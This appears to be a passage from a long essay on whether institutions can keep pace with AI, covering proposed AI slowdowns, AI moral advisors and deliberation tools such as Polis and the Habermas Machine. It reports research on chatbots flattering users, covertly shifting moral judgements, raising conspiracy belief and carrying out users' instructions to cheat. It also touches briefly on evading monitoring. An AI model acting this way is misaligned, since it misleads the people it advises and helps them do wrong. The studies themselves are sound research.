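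| Share of the lag that AI makes ten times faster | New lag | Speed-up | Progress during the lag if technology moves ten times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 18.9 years | 1.2 | 189 years' worth |
| 50% | 12.7 years | 1.8 | 127 years' worth |
| 80% | 6.4 years | 3.6 | 64 years' worth |
| 100% | 2.3 years | 10 | 23 years' worth |

Every step, including elections, would have to go ten times faster to keep progress during the lag at its original level. A share of 50% is probably too high for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the United Nations did not settle on the goal until 1961, and for much of the time before that the superpowers were too hostile to agree. Scientific uncertainty played a larger part in the ozone case, so the share there might be closer to 80%, which would cut the 13-year lag to 3.6 years.

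A tenfold acceleration is also a forecast, and the best available measurement is much lower. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models rose as much in the past year as they would previously have risen in two. If all technology moved twice as fast, a lag of 12.7 years would contain about 25 years of progress at the earlier pace, slightly more than the original 23, so institutions that used AI for half of their work could almost keep up.

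That estimate deserves little weight, however. Anthropic commissioned it and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, and benchmark scores at one company may be a poor guide to technology in general. The calculation also assumes that institutions adopt AI as soon as engineers do, and that the steps happen one after another. If scientists study a danger while politicians wait for an election, finishing the science early may save no time.

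Rapid AI progress could also change the slow steps. Chan and colleagues point out that it might push governments into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce, but it might also draw attention to the problem and lead to reform. They define an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated tools could narrow the gap by checking more work, while automated researchers widen it by producing more work to check. For example, suppose a lab's reviewers can just keep up with its output. If output then rises tenfold and the reviewers become only five times as productive, half of the output will go unreviewed.

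People cannot fix this just by hurrying. In their review of research on AI oversight, Amin and colleagues report that human oversight breaks down at high speed, as tired reviewers begin to approve whatever the system produces. They suggest making some decisions in advance, with gates that automatically halt a release if a model fails a critical test, however well it does on others. The Montreal Protocol's voting rule saves time in a similar way, though both approaches require somebody to agree first to be bound.

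### Whether slow organisations also slow down attackers

Slow institutions may be less dangerous if they also limit how quickly AI changes the world. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. For instance, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They ask whether simulated tests or different regulation could make trials faster, and do not see slow change as a reason to relax.

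They also see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Much of the work of building institutions is open-ended in this sense, since nobody can check in advance whether a treaty will last thirty years. If the gap persists, AI will speed up the design of weapons and software more than the design of good rules.

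Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, argued that fields where safety matters adopt AI decades after its invention. Hospitals and airlines are cautious with good reason, because one serious failure can kill people and lead to lawsuits. A thief who sends a thousand fraudulent messages doesn't mind if 990 fail, and he doesn't need a regulator's approval. So the caution and regulation that delay useful applications may barely slow some harmful ones.

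Organisational problems slow some attackers too. Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to prepare, but its anthrax attack in 1993 hurt nobody because it used a harmless strain. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 13 people, and could have killed far more with purer gas and a better way of spreading it. Armies also take years to buy equipment and train soldiers to use it. The difference in speed between attackers and institutions is probably greatest in cyberattacks, where a few people can act without permission or a laboratory.

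A hospital might need 60 days to repair a new flaw in its software because staff must check that the repair won't disrupt medical equipment. If attackers need only three days to exploit the flaw, the hospital is exposed for 57 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to a few hours and the hospital's to 30 days, the exposure falls to about 30 days. But if AI also finds ten times as many flaws, the total exposure, counting each flaw separately, rises from 57 days to about 300.

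Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they want much more work on resilience, which helps society withstand attacks that nobody prevented. For instance, a hospital with good backups can recover from an attack without paying a ransom. However, resilience depends on the same organisations they describe as slow. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

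### Proposals to slow AI development

If institutions cannot speed up enough, people could slow AI development instead, which would lower g in the three-rate model. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab understood alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". According to Mink's *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, Pachocki wants voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

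On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits that would apply to every AI lab that agreed to them. A lab would have to prove that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also praises competition for preventing a concentration of power, so the limits would have to restrain rivals without turning them into a cartel.

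OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to the word fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss (if the logarithms are natural, as is usual). A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

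The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss, which it measures on private computer code, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7). Models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1). Pachocki expects the next important range to be 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2) and thinks advances in this stage of training are conceivable as soon as 2027.

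Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because a limit on computing power would miss improvements in how efficiently labs use it. OpenAI gave up something to make the proposal, because publishing the figures shows rivals where it stands.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea, publishes Anthropic's own loss figures and offers to collaborate. But he sees three problems with a limit based on loss:

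- Loss misses what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains them by rewarding good results.
- A lab could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker.
- A limit on the first stage would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The first problem is large, since GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. The same article reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents, which supports Kaplan's third worry. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports Anthropic's further concern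 that labs held back by a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a cap would slow AI progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave similarly, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov doubts whether the result would carry over, particularly once labs had to put all their effort into other stages. Even if a cap reduced a tenfold acceleration of all technology to fivefold, about 63 years of progress at the original pace would still occur during a 12.7-year lag.

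Kaplan would also measure finished models' overall capability, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants evaluators inside the labs and independent testers. They would help with another weakness. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders cannot compare the results. A limit that companies check for themselves would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention more than the Chemical Weapons Convention.

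Dario Amodei's proposal of the same week partly avoids the choice of yardstick. He suggests a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model may help improve later ones, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own models. The effect would depend on how long each generation already took. If a new model could build its successor in ten days, there could be 36 generations a year. A 14-day wait would cut that to about 15, and a 90-day wait to fewer than four. If each generation took six months anyway, even the longer wait might make little difference.

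InfoQ also quotes users who suspect both companies of asking for a slowdown to hold back their competitors. They may be right, but a rule can work even when its supporters stand to gain from it. DuPont, the largest maker of ozone-depleting chemicals, came to support international limits in 1986, when it could expect to profit from the substitutes. The limits worked because governments set them and other countries could check them. But they came 13 years after the first warning. On the same schedule, governments would sign an AI treaty in 2035, eight years after Pachocki thinks the next advances could begin.

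## AI advisors and individual moral judgement

People can ask an AI system what to do without waiting for a treaty or an election. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If AI advice improved each user's conduct even slightly, people's dispositions could change much faster than they do when one generation replaces another. They could also get worse just as fast, so the outcome depends largely on what advice people receive and whether they act on it.

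### Three designs for a moral advisor

One design applies the user's own values. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, begin with a woman who cares about the environment but throws her cup in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of or where the rubbish goes. Their software would find this out for her. It would also ask her about various cases, work out her principles from the answers, and rank her options by how well they fit those principles.

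Giubilini and Savulescu base their AI advisor on the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who knows all the non-moral facts and is free of bias, emotion and inconsistency. Unlike Firth's observer, who would give everyone the same answer, the advisor would tell each user only what follows from that user's principles. This could help people who believe in equality but sometimes judge others by racist intuitions. It could also show people that they don't accept their own principles. A utilitarian whose advisor told her to give away half her income might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that she wasn't a utilitarian.

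An advisor that applies the user's own values would help a user with terrible values act on them more consistently. Giubilini and Savulescu raise the case of a psychopath and propose "moral filters", which a panel of experts would help to choose. The filters might, for example, block any advice about killing or stealing. They point out that liberal societies already enforce such rules on everyone. But with these filters, the advisor would no longer apply only the user's values.

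In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) object instead that this advisor would leave its user too passive. She would have little reason to question her values while it worked, and if it broke down, she might decide no better than she did before using it. They propose a Socratic assistant that asks questions and leaves the answers to her. She would always suggest the first solution and make the final decision. In between, the assistant would check her facts, ask what she meant by vague words, point out bad arguments and warn her if she was short of sleep or food.

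Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI could do better than human teachers only if it strengthened people's ability to decide for themselves. For instance, if a manager wanted to dismiss a slow worker "in fairness to the team", an AI assistant could ask what she means by fairness, and whether she would accept the same rule if she fell ill.

A Socratic assistant could still push people toward a particular moral view. If it asked about consequences more often than about promises, it would probably turn some users into consequentialists. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent such bias, but somebody would have to decide which questions were neutral. A user who had already made up his mind could also practise on the assistant until he had a convincing justification.

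An advisor with moral views of its own could tell a bully that he is in the wrong, even if bullying fits his values. Current chatbots are closer to this design than to the other two, because companies train them to refuse some requests and to express disapproval of some conduct. The design's weakness is that the advisor's views might be mistaken. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) suggests a hybrid method for building human morality into AI, with the allocation of donor kidneys as a test case.

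Lara and Deckers make five objections to an extreme version, in which people simply obey the machine:

1. People disagree about which ethical theory it should follow.
2. Designers make errors, and hardware fails.
3. A computer cannot be a moral agent.
4. A fixed moral code would prevent moral progress.
5. People who no longer made moral decisions would lose their sense of morality.

Advances in AI have weakened the third objection the most. Lara and Deckers imagine a man who finds unfamiliar animals on a beach and is about to boil them like mussels when they speak to him. They think a computer would keep treating the animals as mussels, because its designers had to choose the relevant features in advance. A current chatbot would almost certainly point out that animals that talk are a special case, whether or not it felt anything about them. The other objections are much weaker against an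 advisor that people are free to ignore, but become stronger again if people hardly ever ignore it.

### What a conversation can change

An advisor can only help people who are willing to change their minds. In a 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, more than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons. They then discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against those reasons. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A follow-up experiment found a similar fall when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

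Costello and others reported in 2026 that GPT-4o could also increase belief in conspiracy theories, by about as much as it could reduce it. But it misled people much less effectively when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. The honest side therefore has some advantage in arguments about conspiracies. This advantage may be smaller in moral arguments, because a chatbot can often argue for leniency or strictness without saying anything false.

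In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this on 53 young people in Hong Kong. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings, and four with another chatbot that avoided moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above five and for strictness if it was below five.

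Participants' ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. Among the 26 people with data for both directions, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when it argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Two weeks later, the ratings had moved slightly further, to 4.7 and 7.0. Ratings of the scenarios participants had discussed with the other chatbot hardly changed.

Teng and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.74 for leniency and 1.58 for strictness, where 1 means a shift as large as the typical spread of ratings. These look high, because dividing each shift by the average standard deviation before and after the conversation gives about 0.45 and 0.95. The effect sizes grew over the next two weeks, but the further change in the ratings themselves was too small to distinguish from chance.

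Another problem with the design is that the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. Someone who usually rates an act at 6 may give it an 8 one day, and will probably give a lower number next time. The steady average for the other chatbot does not rule this out, because it was already close to the middle, so falls in the high ratings and rises in the low ones would have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses excluded this explanation, but a larger study could settle the question by having the chatbot sometimes push people away from the middle.

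The claim that participants did not notice the persuasion is also weaker than it sounds. Teng and colleagues infer it from the fact that participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing, but people can like a chatbot and still know that it is trying to persuade them.

Even if the shifts were real, they may have been shallow, since the conversations had little consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the same acts. I think the study is fair evidence that a chatbot can change people's opinions of particular acts for a couple of weeks, but weak evidence that it can change their values.

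### Advice that flatters

Chatbots are more likely to be sycophantic, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of good advice, than to have secret instructions to change people's morals. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum had decided that the writer of every one of these posts had behaved badly, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

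Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. (An October 2025 version included only two.) In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. Endorsement made them 28% less willing to repair the relationship in one experiment and 21% less willing in the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot, and the difference was 10%, or about half a point on a seven-point scale.

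That smaller figure is probably the best guide to ordinary life, because people know much more about their own quarrels than a chatbot does. But there was a large difference in the letters participants wrote to the other person. Of those who had used the critical AI, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had used the sycophantic one. One possible reason is that the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

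Cheng and colleagues did not include a group that received no advice. Their experiments therefore show that flattery leaves people less willing to apologise than criticism does, but not that it leaves them less willing than they would have been without advice. The researchers tried to write neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an experiment by Rathje and others, covering four political issues, in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. But according to Conlon and Schwardmann, ordinary models had no such effect, and the changes came only from models that the experimenters had made unusually sycophantic or disagreeable.

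### From judgement to conduct

Conlon and Schwardmann studied people's actual choices, mostly with real money at stake. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten tasks from a set of 30. In one task, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger, who would usually receive double that amount. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before deciding.

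The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the person was already inclined to do. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their first leaning. Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. Talking to the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22, about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

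This is probably because even a flattering chatbot mentions things people hadn't thought of. The chatbot also made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer. When the researchers told it to be more sycophantic, 77% of the considerations it raised supported the user, and it no longer had any clear effect on the gap.

This does not contradict the experiments on quarrels, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a flattering AI with no AI, while Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with a critical one. Flattery could leave someone less willing to apologise than criticism would, but no worse than if they had decided alone. People also have more pride at stake in a quarrel with a sister than in a decision about $3.

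Eight of the 30 tasks had a moral side, and the effect in those was about the same. But people who move away from their first leaning don't necessarily behave better. If the average pattern held in the task with the stranger, people who leaned towards meanness would have sent a little more and people who leaned towards generosity a little less, so the total would hardly have changed.

AI advice can make people behave worse. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result, with more pay for higher numbers. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who got no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some of them were already lying. Those who read AI-written advice to lie averaged 4.59, more than twice as far above 3.5. AI-written advice to be honest had no effect, and people who read it averaged 4.00.

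Advice from other people had almost exactly the same effects, and knowing that an AI had written the advice made no difference. *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) found the same asymmetry with an older model. The asymmetry probably arises because people who are tempted to cheat welcome an excuse, but already know that they should be honest. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, participants who had read dishonest advice also considered lying more justifiable.

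The advice was a short text from GPT-J, a very weak model by current standards, and participants could not argue back. A long conversation with a modern chatbot might do more to make people honest, as it did to make their beliefs about conspiracy theories more accurate. I know of no experiment that has shown this effect on honesty when people can gain by lying.

### Letting a machine do it

People may also behave worse when an AI acts for them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants earned more if they, or a machine acting for them, reported higher dice rolls. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they had to write exact rules for the machine, about 75% asked for honest reports. When they chose example data to train it, about half did. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize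 accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

The 15% figure depends on a strict definition, because the researchers counted every other dial position as at least partial cheating. The overall pattern is still convincing, and it appeared again in a second experiment. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to tell anyone to lie, or even admit to himself that he wants them to.

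When people gave ordinary written instructions, they did not ask machines to cheat much more than they asked humans to. In the dice task, their requests to machines were no more dishonest than their requests to human helpers. In a second task, which involved declaring earnings for tax, they told machines to declare 83% and humans 85%. Machines and humans differed more in how often they obeyed. Human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing lost them money. GPT-4 and three other models carried out about 60% of these instructions in the tax task and 95% in the dice task.

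A specific ban at the end of the user's instructions reduced the cheating most. A general reminder about honesty worked less well. Companies have released much more capable models since then, so these percentages may not apply today. The difference in obedience matters more than the cheating over dice, because large crimes usually need accomplices. Suppose a plan needs five helpers who decide independently. If each has a 40% chance of going along with it, all five will do so about 1% of the time. If each has a 95% chance, all five will do so about 77% of the time.

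Most people would be far more likely to refuse to help with a massacre than to refuse to misreport a dice roll, and companies also train their models to refuse harmful requests. But a model that refuses only some of these requests would still remove part of a protection that societies have always had without designing it.

Delegation can also help people cooperate. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* concerns a game in which a group has to contribute enough money to prevent a shared disaster. People cooperated more when they delegated their decisions to artificial agents, plausibly because they had to choose a policy in advance, before they could get annoyed by other players' selfishness. People think about very different things when they delegate by planning how to avoid a disaster than when they delegate by setting a dial marked "profit".

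### Who steers the advisor

The same ability to persuade can make someone more tolerant or more cruel, so its effect on moral change depends on what designers want and what users reward. Cheng and colleagues are pessimistic about this. Their participants rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted them more and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. A company that trains a model on such ratings will tend to get more flattery, even if nobody there wants it.

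More encouragingly, Conlon and Schwardmann found that their participants considered the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also tested 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. Perhaps people like approval but notice when there is too much of it. If so, competition would stop companies from making chatbots ever more flattering, but it wouldn't make the chatbots as critical as a good friend.

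How sycophantic a model seems also depends on how researchers access it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that researchers usually test models through programming interfaces, while most people use chat apps, which companies often tune for warmth. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, tested the 54 models through programming interfaces. A model could therefore do well in a published test and still flatter people who use it in a chat app.

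Removing flattery from AI advice may also remove a sense of empathy that people value. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which tested a new measure on 877 people, found that conversations people rated as sycophantic also tended to seem empathetic. Companies can't rely on warnings to solve the problem of sycophancy, so they have to change the advice itself. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), labels changed what people thought of a sycophantic AI, but its advice still influenced them.

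Control over AI advice is a form of power. A government or company that could shift a billion people's moral judgements by half a point would not need to convince any of them completely. It could lead users to judge its own conduct more leniently and its rivals' more strictly. Users would find this hard to detect if each saw only their own conversations.

### Whether the most dangerous people would listen

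Members of the apocalyptic residual would have as little reason to consult an AI that advised against their plans as to volunteer for drug treatment. They could also ignore its advice or use an open-weight model without filters.

AI advisors might still reach some of them. Some people probably talk to a chatbot about a grievance long before they plan an attack, and the work on conspiracy theories suggests that patient, specific arguments can sway even committed believers. But those believers had agreed to take part in a study, so they were at least willing to talk.

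Suppose 30% of potential attackers discussed their plans with a good AI advisor, and it changed the minds of a fifth of those. That would reduce the number of potential attackers by 6%. If the number of people with the means to attack was growing by 6% a year, that growth would cancel the reduction in about a year. A bad advisor could increase the number of potential attackers. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, models endorsed 47% of statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Forgery is far less serious than mass murder, but a chatbot may push a lonely man with a grievance towards violence just by repeatedly agreeing that he has been wronged.

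Advice could matter more for the few leaders who can start or prevent a war. A president deciding whether to retaliate for an attack may have staff who are afraid to disagree with him. An honest AI advisor could tell him what they won't, and could ask how the other side is likely to see his next move. A sycophantic one would use its extensive knowledge to support what he already wanted to do.

None of these experiments tested leaders, and the leaders who most need criticism may be the least likely to accept it. Much would depend on whether rules or colleagues required them to hear the advice, which is a question about institutions more than individual judgement.

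### Lost skill and shared opinions

Good advice could still do harm if people came to depend on it. People who hand their moral decisions to machines may become less confident and less able to make those decisions themselves, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor, cited by Lara and Deckers, calls moral deskilling. Lara and Deckers also cite Aristotle's idea that developing moral understanding through practice is part of a good life. On that view, people who relied on a machine would lose something even if it were always right.

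A Socratic assistant partly answers this, since the user does most of the reasoning. Giubilini and Savulescu instead argue that their advisor would sometimes give advice its users found hard to accept, forcing them to rethink their principles. That seems right for people who argue with the advice, but less so for people in a hurry.

People often give up skills without much harm. Many drivers can no longer find their way with a paper map, but they still get home, and they soon notice if their satnav fails. Giving up moral judgement may be riskier, because someone whose moral advisor has gone wrong might notice only by using the judgement he has stopped practising. This makes deskilling most dangerous when someone has changed the advisor on purpose.

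There is very little evidence about how serious deskilling is. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their first leanings than others did. This suggests that regular use doesn't make people easier to flatter, but it doesn't show how well they reason without AI. Most of the other experiments lasted minutes, which is too short to detect deskilling that would take years.

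If millions of people consult a few similar models, their opinions may also become more alike. Teng and colleagues warn of a loss of diversity in how people think. The narrowing of the gap between people with opposite leanings by about a fifth could be an early sign of this, although anyone more worried about extremism would see it as a cure for polarisation. On some questions, such as whether to release a plague, agreement would be welcome.

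When many people ask the same AI for moral advice, the danger is that they will all make the same mistake. Suppose a thousand people each ask a different friend about the same moral question, and each friend has a 10% chance of being wrong. About a hundred people will get bad advice, and the other nine hundred can argue with them. If all thousand ask the same AI, which is wrong only 5% of the time, they will get better advice on average. But when the AI is wrong, all thousand will get bad advice, and none of them will have better advice to offer the others.

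One reply is to offer many advisors. Giubilini and Savulescu imagine a Catholic version, a utilitarian version and others. Lara and Deckers object that separate systems could make it harder for their users to agree. They also argue that moral progress needs dissent, and give the example of slavery, which many people once accepted. An advisor trained on most Europeans' moral opinions in 1680 would have given the first Quakers who doubted slavery persuasive arguments that they were mistaken.

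## AI tools for public deliberation

AI advisors work on one person at a time, but parliaments and treaty conferences need many people to accept the same proposal. Deliberation tools are meant to help with that. If they let opponents sooner find terms they can all accept, institutions could respond faster to new dangers, which would raise r in the three-rate model. Polis, the best-known tool, looks for agreement on short statements that participants have written, while Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes new statements for them.

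### How Polis finds common ground

Polis is open-source software for consulting large numbers of people online. A consultation runs roughly as follows:

1. The organiser writes some short statements about an issue.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They cannot reply to each other, but they can add statements of their own for others to vote on.
3. The software turns the votes into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together.
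4. It divides the people on the map into between two and five groups.
5. It reports which statements divide the groups and which have support in all of them.

A proposal can have majority support without being popular in every group. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) gives each statement in a two-sided debate a bridging score, min(p_A, p_B), the lower of the two groups' levels of support. Suppose a town is arguing about a shopping street, with 800 people in a group that dislikes cars and 200 in a group that depends on them. Closing the street completely has the support of 95% of the first group and 10% of the second. Closing it only on Sundays has the support of 70% and 65%. Complete closure has more support overall, 78% compared with 69%, but its bridging score is only 10%, compared with 65% for Sunday closure.

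The same paper found that highly ambiguous statements did not win over opponents and made supporters less enthusiastic. This is evidence against the worry that the statements everybody accepts will be too vague to mean anything, and concrete compromises may do better.

Still, the results depend on choices that participants never see. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) studied 119 Polis consultations with nearly 7 million votes. The software always looks for at least two groups, so it may divide a public that largely agrees. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, he got the same number as Polis in only 70 of 112 cases. The usual settings also show people popular statements far more often than unpopular ones. Other things equal, a statement with ten "agree" votes gets 121 times the priority of one with ten "disagree" votes, although a bug switched this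 weighting off between March 2025 and July 2026. In consultations that stayed open to new statements, the typical participant voted on only about 15% of the available statements, so the conversation may have looked more harmonious than it was.

### Taiwan and Uber

Polis became famous through its use in Taiwan. After students occupied the parliament in 2014 to protest against a trade agreement with China, volunteer programmers and the government set up a consultation process called vTaiwan. In 2015 it used Polis to consult the public about Uber, whose drivers were carrying passengers without taxi licences. Participants divided into supporters and opponents of the company, but large majorities on both sides wanted insured drivers and fair competition. Officials then discussed the results with Uber and the taxi industry in a public meeting, and new rules in 2016 reflected several of the shared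 points.

This is probably the best example of such a tool influencing a decision. However, Gelauff notes that Polis was only part of a larger process, so we can't say how much of the result was due to the software. Agreement among participants didn't settle the dispute with Uber. The company suspended its service in early 2017 after the government sharply increased fines, and returned two months later with licensed car-hire firms.

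By the organisers' count, vTaiwan had handled 26 issues by 2018, and about 80% of them had led to government action. Most of the issues concerned the digital economy, such as online alcohol sales. The government did not have to follow the results.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

The Habermas Machine takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on groups of about five people. Each question took about 15 minutes:

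1. Members privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, judging by what that member had written.
4. The software combined the predicted rankings, as if in an election, and showed the group the leading drafts.
5. Members ranked those drafts themselves and privately criticised the winner.
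6. The software wrote revised statements in response to the criticism, and members ranked them again.

The simulated election tends to favour compromises. Suppose two members want to lower the voting age, two want to keep it at 18, and one wants to try 16 in local elections first. If the trial is everyone else's second choice, it beats each of the other options by three votes to two, although only one person ranked it first. Tessler, Evans and colleagues write in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026) that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements people endorsed.

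### What the experiments found

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 British adults, most of them recruited through an online platform. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the AI's statements with a human mediator's and preferred the AI's 56% of the time.

The AI had a modest advantage over amateur mediators, who were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus. People tended to prefer longer statements, and the AI's were about 20 words longer, but it kept its lead in endorsements after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised people's opinions fairly or included the minority view.

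More interestingly, the groups became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Across three sets of groups, the average score rose by about 8 points. One person joining the majority in a three-to-two group adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to roughly one such change for every five discussions. In the first set, everyone was on the same side in 23% of discussions at the start and 39% at the end.

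Agreement hardly changed in 75 groups that exchanged opinions without a mediator. But when groups preferred the human mediator's statement to the AI's, an exploratory analysis found a similar rise in agreement to the one seen with AI mediation. The benefit may therefore come from mediation in general, in which case the AI's main advantage is that it takes seconds and costs very little.

Opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in about 30% of the discussions that began with a disagreement, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Yet by the researchers' measure, the statements gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. People in the minority made up 29% of these groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

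Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the British population, in three weekly sessions, and agreement rose again. Support for reducing the prison population went from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier to seek asylum went from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike members of a full citizens' assembly, participants did not hear from experts. The Habermas Machine does not check facts either, so a group that starts with a false belief could end up with a well-written statement of it. The researchers measured opinions only immediately afterwards, so the study does not show whether the changes lasted.

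A deeper objection is that the system has the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites a critic, Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be designed to produce consensus. Participants in these experiments never spoke to each other, and people can all approve of a statement without having thought through an argument together. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement would still be useful to a legislature, but it would not settle what the law should say.

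No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with human mediators. The 2026 paper by Tessler, Evans and colleagues discusses how to make the system fair and use it with larger groups, and draws its evidence from the original experiments.

Field trials are under way, including Waves, a €1 million project in two English council areas. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, by Demos, the think tank that leads the project, reports that more than 1,200 people in Camden, London, answered the project's first question, on adult social care. That is a good turnout for a local consultation, but it does not show whether the council will make a better decision. Some people may also stay away because of the AI. In a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans, people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI and expected the discussion to be worse.

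### From five people to a thousand

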